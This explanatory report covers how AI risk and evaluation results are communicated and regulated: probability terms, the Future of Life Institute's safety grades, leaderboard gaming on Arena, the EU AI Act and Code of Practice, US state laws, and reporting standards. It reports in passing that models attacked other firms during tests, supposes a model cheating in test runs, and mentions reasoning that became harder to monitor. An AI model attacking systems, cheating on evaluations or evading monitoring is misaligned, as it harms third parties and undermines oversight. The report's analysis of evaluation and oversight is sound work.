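The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what probabilities they thought the terms expressed. Their answers often differed from the panel's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them. The answers also varied with people's views on climate change.

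Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, underestimating the probability of likely events and overestimating that of unlikely ones. When the sentences gave the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people gave answers closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms. Putting the number in the sentence evidently works better than defining the terms in a table elsewhere in the report.

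Developers' phrases such as "very low" risk have no published definition. If readers also interpret these phrases as closer to 50% than intended, they could overestimate the risk many times over. For example, if a company uses "very low" for a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a reader takes it to mean 5%, the reader overestimates the risk by a factor of 500. Another reader may take the same phrase to mean that nothing can go wrong. The climate studies offer limited guidance because the lowest term on the panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, and many estimates of AI catastrophe fall in that range.

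The company also needs an actual estimate before it can add the number. If staff invented a range to satisfy a format, the phrase would be easier to understand but no more accurate.

### Letter grades for companies

Most readers understand a school grade without a definition, which makes grades attractive to campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), describes the purpose as making companies' practices comparable and creating "reputational pressure" on them to improve.

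The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and surveyed the companies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer read the evidence in the domains they knew about and gave each company a letter grade for each domain. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

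The Institute then converted the letters to numbers using the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, averaged the six domain scores, and converted the result back to a letter.

The last step involves a choice that few readers will notice. The published letters fit a rule of rounding down, under which a company gets the highest grade whose value it has fully reached. Rounding to the nearest grade instead would change six of the nine letters:

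| Company | Average | Published grade | Nearest grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

One of the Institute's key findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. With the other rounding rule, only Mistral would have failed.

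The letters also exaggerate some changes and hide others. The Institute marks OpenAI as having fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition. Its average is 0.02 below a C+, so it may have fallen by as little as 0.02. If five reviewers grade each domain, raising one reviewer's grade in one domain from C to C+ would add 0.06 (0.3/5) to that domain's average and 0.01 to the overall average. Two such changes would have brought OpenAI up to a C+. OpenAI also had a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), with an average of 2.10. A year later its average is 0.18 higher, but its grade is the same.

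Readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, because the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Four reviewers who all give a C produce the same average as two who give a B and two who give a D. Averaging letters also assumes that the step from F to D is as large as the step from C to B, which ordinal grades can't establish.

The six domains count equally, which strongly affects the result. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI also received a D+ for existential safety, so someone who cares mainly about catastrophe would see no difference between the two companies in that domain. The Institute's text gives C− as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in its table is D+.

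### What a company's grade measures

The Index grades companies' practices, but a reader can easily mistake the grades for a measure of how dangerous the companies' models are. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. A company with a better grade can even have a more dangerous model. The Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company with a much weaker model and no published safety plan would get a worse grade than Anthropic, although its model could do less damage.

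Grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it.

Mistral, a French company, came last in its first appearance on the list. It told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, NDTV reported. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the Institute had contacted the company "many, many times" and received no answer to the survey.

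In his reply, Tegmark explains why the evidence on Mistral is thin but doesn't address whether the test is fair to open models. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Preventing this is very hard once users have their own copy, but that is arguably a real risk of open models and not a flaw in the test. Other indicators, such as a published safety framework or a policy for whistleblowers, apply equally to developers of open and closed models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models and scored higher, so openness alone doesn't explain Mistral's last place.

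News reports can misstate even a simple ranking. The same AFP report put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the Institute's table puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

### How votes become a rating

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets the public grade AI models. A user types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site's ranking is prominent enough that the Future of Life Institute used it to help choose which companies to grade.

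The site's founders, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), began with the Elo system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A model rated 100 points higher has a 64% chance, and one rated 200 points higher has a 76% chance. Ratings can therefore predict the result between two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat C 76% of the time.

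Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline. Later in 2023, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that a tie counts as one win and one loss, while a clear vote counts double. The zero point is also arbitrary, and the site set it by giving one older model a rating of 1,114.

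The top of the ranking is fragile. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes from the period when GPT-4 models led for those that most affected the ranking. Removing two of them changed which model came first. In both, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one. This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would hardly ever have this effect. Basketball ratings were almost as sensitive. The result mainly shows that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied.

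LMArena, as the site's operator later called itself, therefore publishes a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could hold given the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Someone who sees "rank 3, spread 1 to 6" is less likely to attach much importance to third place.

The predicted odds are less accurate for two versions of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between such versions were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. Near-copies differ in only a few details, which voters can agree about more easily. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but for a customer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, direct votes between the two are a better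 guide.

The leaderboard measures what users like, which may not be what is true or safe. In April 2025, it listed a special version of Meta's Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The operator then added the version the public could download.

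### Selective submission

Developers can also improve a rating by entering many models and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes and found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased models. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site published scores only for the models that companies released.

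Choosing the highest of several scores raises the expected result even if all the models are equally good. Suppose each rating has a standard error of 11 points. The highest of 10 ratings will then be about 17 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 22 points too high. By the formula above, a 22-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. That difference is small, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

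Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, since a 17-point gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company that can pick its best score benefits from such chance differences.

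The dispute over the size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but report it as about 100 points from 10 models in one passage and about 50 points from 20 models in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the models vary. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the effect disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good.

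New votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having tuned a model to Arena's voters or show how many attempts it took. Willison criticised an earlier reply by LMArena for not addressing the incentive that hidden results create. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train models that its voters like. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% without such data. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided those comparisons.

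Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

The operator has since changed some rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Companies may still test several versions in private, and the policy doesn't require Arena to publish results for the versions they abandon.

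### Which format suits which reader

A format can help people understand a figure without making them trust it, and neither understanding nor trust guarantees a better decision. The climate studies measured comprehension, which was better when a word appeared with its numerical range in the same sentence. That is probably the best format for a general reader when a credible range exists. When it doesn't, a plain account of what the model did in a test is less likely to mislead than an undefined rating of "low".

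Trust is a poor goal by itself, because people should trust a weak estimate less. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that an honest range usually does little damage to its publisher's reputation. Publishers who want readers to use the range should also explain whether it is wide or narrow for that kind of figure.

Letter grades are useful to people who want to pressure companies or compare their policies, if they look at the grade for each domain. They are a bad guide for a parent or an employer choosing a safe chatbot. Vote-based ratings help a business that wants answers its customers will like, especially if it converts the gap in ratings into expected wins, since "52 votes out of 100" is easier to understand than "17 points ahead". These ratings are weak evidence that the answers are correct. Specialists need the underlying data, and Arena serves them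 better than the Index because it publishes its method and some of its votes.

There is least evidence on how these formats affect people's decisions. The experiments on ranges and probability terms asked people what they believed and how much they trusted the information, but didn't ask them to make a decision that understanding the figure better would improve. A company could therefore adopt the clearest format in these studies and still not know whether it would lead customers to use the model more safely.

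## What do laws ask for, and how do regulators use it?

An ordinary reader can only accept or reject a published score, but a regulator can demand the evidence behind it and fine a company that gives false answers. The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what AI developers must hand over. Its AI Act regulates AI systems, such as recruitment software, according to their risk, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

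### The EU's computing threshold

The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such abilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also decide to add a model to this group, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

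A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters and the same text takes 1.8 × 10²⁵, above it. The calculation doesn't account for what the text is about or who will use the model. If the smaller model were trained mainly on virology papers and the larger one on novels, the smaller one could be more dangerous, but only the larger one would cross the threshold.

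The Act's definition covers abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the threshold is a fixed number, so it becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the best ones cross 10²⁵ operations. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer cover it.

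Lawmakers expected some of this. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold "initial" and recommends supplementing it with benchmarks. The experts who drafted the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could be above the threshold within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

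The Commission must revise the threshold when necessary, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The amended Act of July 2026 keeps the same threshold. For now, a company whose model crosses it can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes.

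### Risk estimates in the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and they can follow the Code of Practice to show that they do. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must comply with the Act in some other way.

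The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (Measure 3.4), in numbers, ordered categories or words. An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contained performance indicators, some quantitative. The third draft dropped them and gave companies more freedom in how they achieve the Code's aims, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

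Developers also have to divide each major risk into tiers and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a developer can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Astra has already reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI would need to add a higher tier for cyberattacks to satisfy the Code, perhaps in the separate framework it wrote for legal purposes.

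When developers compare a model with a tier, they must leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a test and a model scores 54%. If better tools have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 8 points after release, a margin of 8 points would be sensible, and the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin. A developer that chose 3 points would place the same model below the tier, and officials would have to show that 3 points was too few.

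### What developers have to explain

The Code is much more specific about the narrative. Before releasing a model, a developer has to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measures 7.2 and 7.3, the report includes:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail
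- the assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where possible, a comparison with how humans do
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

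The most useful item for a regulator may be the conditions under which a developer's risk judgment would no longer hold. A developer might write that it considers the risk acceptable because its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and that this judgment would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around them. If that happens, the developer has to update the report. Officials can enforce this requirement even if the risk estimate is a single word.

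The samples let officials look for faults that a score doesn't show. Five are often too few, though the AI Office can ask for more. If a model cheated in 30% of its test runs, five random samples would include at least one case 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If it cheated in 1% of runs, they would include one only 5% of the time, and officials would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

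The Code also sets a standard for the tests. Developers can meet it by using large enough samples, checking statistical significance, keeping test questions out of the training data and describing how the test differs from real conditions. Failures to do these things are among the weaknesses Bean and colleagues found in published benchmarks.

The public receives much less than the AI Office. The office gets the full Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if the developer first sends an interim version. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk (Measure 10.2). The developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. The public can also learn from independent evaluators. Developers have to give these evaluators access to models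 and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

### When a low score brings an exemption

In one part of the Code, benchmark scores directly affect a developer's duties. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one whose risks it has already judged acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside evaluators free access to the model.

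Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but here they benefit from low ones, which are easy to produce by giving a model poor tools or too little time. They also benefit from running fewer tests. If a new model is exactly as capable as the old one, it has about a 50% chance of scoring lower on a single benchmark, but only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of scoring lower on all of five independent benchmarks. The Code guards against abuse by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a wide enough safety margin and no other reason to believe the risk has grown. Officials can enforce these conditions only by examining how the developer chose and ran the tests.

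### Combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a capability trigger combined with safety benchmarks would work better than a trigger based on computing power. Safety benchmarks test whether a model produces harmful answers or behaves dangerously. The main reason given for including them is that a less capable model can still be dangerous. A general reasoning test, for example, might not reveal that a model can explain how to make a dangerous biological agent. Vanschoren wrote the paper as an outside expert, and it doesn't represent the position of the Centre or the Commission.

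Thorough safety tests require experts and are expensive, so Vanschoren would reserve them for models that reach a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. Suppose 200 models come out in a year, and a thorough evaluation costs €500,000 and a quick one €5,000. Testing all 200 thoroughly would cost €100 million. Testing all 200 quickly and 20 of them thoroughly would cost €11 million. This approach depends on the quick tests being good enough to pick the right 20, which is hardest for the less capable but dangerous models that worry Vanschoren.

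He acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still immature. One survey he cites covers 144 of them. Many test something very narrow, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly well developed, while tests for manipulation are at an early stage.

An open model can also score well on a safety benchmark because of refusals that users later train away. Regulators could reasonably use a bad safety score to add a model to the systemic-risk group, but a good score would be a weak reason to remove one.

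### Forecasts of future tiers

The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the taskforce discussed these forecasts at its third meeting. The Commission is considering combining forecasts from the whole industry, including trends in computing power and training methods.

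Officials can soon check these forecasts against what happens, unlike most estimates of catastrophe. One surprise proves little, such as a developer passing a tier in February after giving a 20% chance of passing it by March. But if developers pass tiers by the forecast date in half the cases where they gave a 20% chance, officials will know that the industry underestimates its progress. The forecasts are harder to combine because each company defines its own tiers. A forecast that five companies will pass their next tier within a year could describe five events of very different seriousness.

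### What the Commission has requested

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Some news reports, including Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), link the figure of 30 to safety measures, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that far fewer companies may have received the safety questions.

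A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law. But the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, and it can test the model if the answers are insufficient. It is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission wanted information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other firms during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, and noted that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The reported requests concern the companies' safety practices, and none of these accounts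 mentions a decision based on a benchmark score or risk estimate.

After some people in the industry said that AI might wipe out humanity, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, suggested that this could be marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't sell it. If regulators applied this reasoning to published risk levels, developers would have a reason to choose milder words. A regulator needs to know that a model like Astra is "Critical" even if its safeguards are good enough for release.

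### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify a probability, so developers can choose how to express likelihood, as in the EU.

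New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on publication and incident reports. The main differences are:

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, where necessary | Safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessment | Safety framework |
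| Officials only | Full Model Report, incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | AI Office and independent evaluators | Attorney General, with no compulsory audit | A new state office and the Attorney General |

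California gives the public more information by default, because a large developer has to publish its whole framework. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must say what type of information it removed and why. The EU gives officials much more information. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for inadequate safety measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

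California has since begun to regulate the people who check developers' claims. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes both laws and their main difficulty, which is that developers hire the evaluators who judge them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the two laws, said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Arrangements such as OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication raise this concern.

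Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares letting AI developers choose their own evaluators to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Suppose any one evaluator has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw in an AI model. If officials assigned the evaluator, the model would pass 30% of the time. If the developer could try three independent evaluators and use the most favourable result, it would pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have also called for evaluators to control what they publish and to have the same access to models as a company's own safety staff.

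Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that compulsory audits can have another drawback, because organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that exist only for show. Much depends on what the law accepts as an adequate audit. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on that standard and on whether developers should have to accept evaluators working inside the company.

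### Fixed triggers or judgement?

Before training starts, a developer can calculate whether a model will cross a computing threshold, which no benchmark allows, so it can plan for the legal duties. Officials can check the figure against the company's hardware and electricity use, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. Two officials who look at the same records should also reach the same answer, which makes the duty hard to evade in court.

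The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated, and those with the power to change it may not do so. Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size. This would stay closer to the Act's definition, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because a rival might announce a larger run in the meantime.

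Requirements that rely on judgement adapt better than computing thresholds. When Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, no computing threshold would have detected the change, but a developer that follows the Code has to consider whether such a change undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. These requirements are hard to enforce, however, because words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" let a developer defend almost any decision, and only officials who understand the tests can challenge it.

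A fixed number therefore works better for deciding which developers have to report on their models than for deciding which risks are acceptable. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to write an unnecessary report. But an error could keep a useful product off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it if the same number were used to decide whether a company could release a model. The EU mostly uses numbers for the first purpose, but it needs people to read the reports. The experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, with higher pay so that it could compete with AI companies for them.

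## What should be written beside a score?

The EU's AI Office can demand details that a developer leaves out of its Model Report. Everyone else relies on what developers publish, mostly in system cards. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers use such documents unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Several groups have therefore proposed standards for the text that accompanies a test result.

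### The STREAM standard

The most detailed of these standards covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, which they revised after feedback from 23 experts in governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** which ability the test measures, what kind of attacker the developer has in mind, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability, and an example question with an answer
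- **Construction and scoring:** the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and how far graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and limits
- **Performance:** average or best results, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how well people did on the test, who they were and how much time they had, or the reason for leaving out a human comparison
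- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, a developer gets half a point for listing its elicitation methods, and a full point if it also explains how its staff designed the prompts and what limits they set on time and tokens. This information has to be in the system card. If a benchmark's designers measured how well experts do, the developer gets no credit unless it repeats the result in the card.

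A STREAM score describes only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a system card can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### What three system cards left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two analysts usually judged each test independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

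They counted 23 criteria, apparently because they treated alternatives such as human and automated grading as a single criterion. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one card, another eight were partly met at best, and no card met the remaining seven. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria than the cards did together. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

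Developers could fix part of this by copying one another. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Some of the omissions could lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. On the virology test, OpenAI reported a score of 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder format in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably could no longer distinguish the two models. OpenAI did name the format in its card, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but it would have helped to add that the easier format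 could hide a difference between models.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the experts took the test in a harder format. Results close to or above expert level are far more worrying than a modest gain over the previous model.

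Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example. Readers therefore can't tell whether the questions ask for facts that anyone could look up or for help in planning an attack. Anthropic could have shown one question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

None of the three developers provided an example question, fully described its elicitation or said concretely what would have changed its conclusion. Three cards from one season are a small sample, though, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives an indicative threshold for each of its main biology tests, so readers can at least see which scores OpenAI would have found reassuring.

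### NIST's guidance and evaluation cards

STREAM covers one kind of danger. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces voluntary draft guidance, published in January 2026, for automated benchmarks in any field. The three parts of the guidance cover choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The main audience is technical staff who run tests, as it is for the guidance that NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published in July. The NAAIMES guidance excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. Official advice therefore covers how to produce a number better than how to explain it to someone who has to act on it.

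Two research groups have proposed standard summaries for such readers, both called evaluation cards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting and concludes that a report should be easy to write, read and find. Its card lists each ability with the benchmark, the scoring rule and the type of prompt, followed by safety tests and outside assessments. The group also wants developers to provide a way to challenge a claim, with published deadlines for a response.

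The sample cards are based on public information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists eleven capability results and 63 languages, but the rows for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. An ordinary announcement would not mention safety tests, and few readers would notice. The empty row makes the gap visible, although it doesn't show whether the developer skipped the tests or kept the results private.

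*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its software combines existing databases into one record for each result and shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

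Reuel and colleagues applied the software to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found large gaps:

- For 96.5% of the results they checked, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 fields.
- In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.
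- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups.

These figures probably overstate how much developers conceal. The software reads databases and leaderboards, so a field can be blank even though the developer published the information in a long system card. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. The settings most often missing are the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answer is, and these matter less to most readers than whether the safeguards were on. But if readers have to search several documents for a setting, they are not much better off than if it had been left out.

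### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University measure openness more broadly, including what companies disclose about training and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

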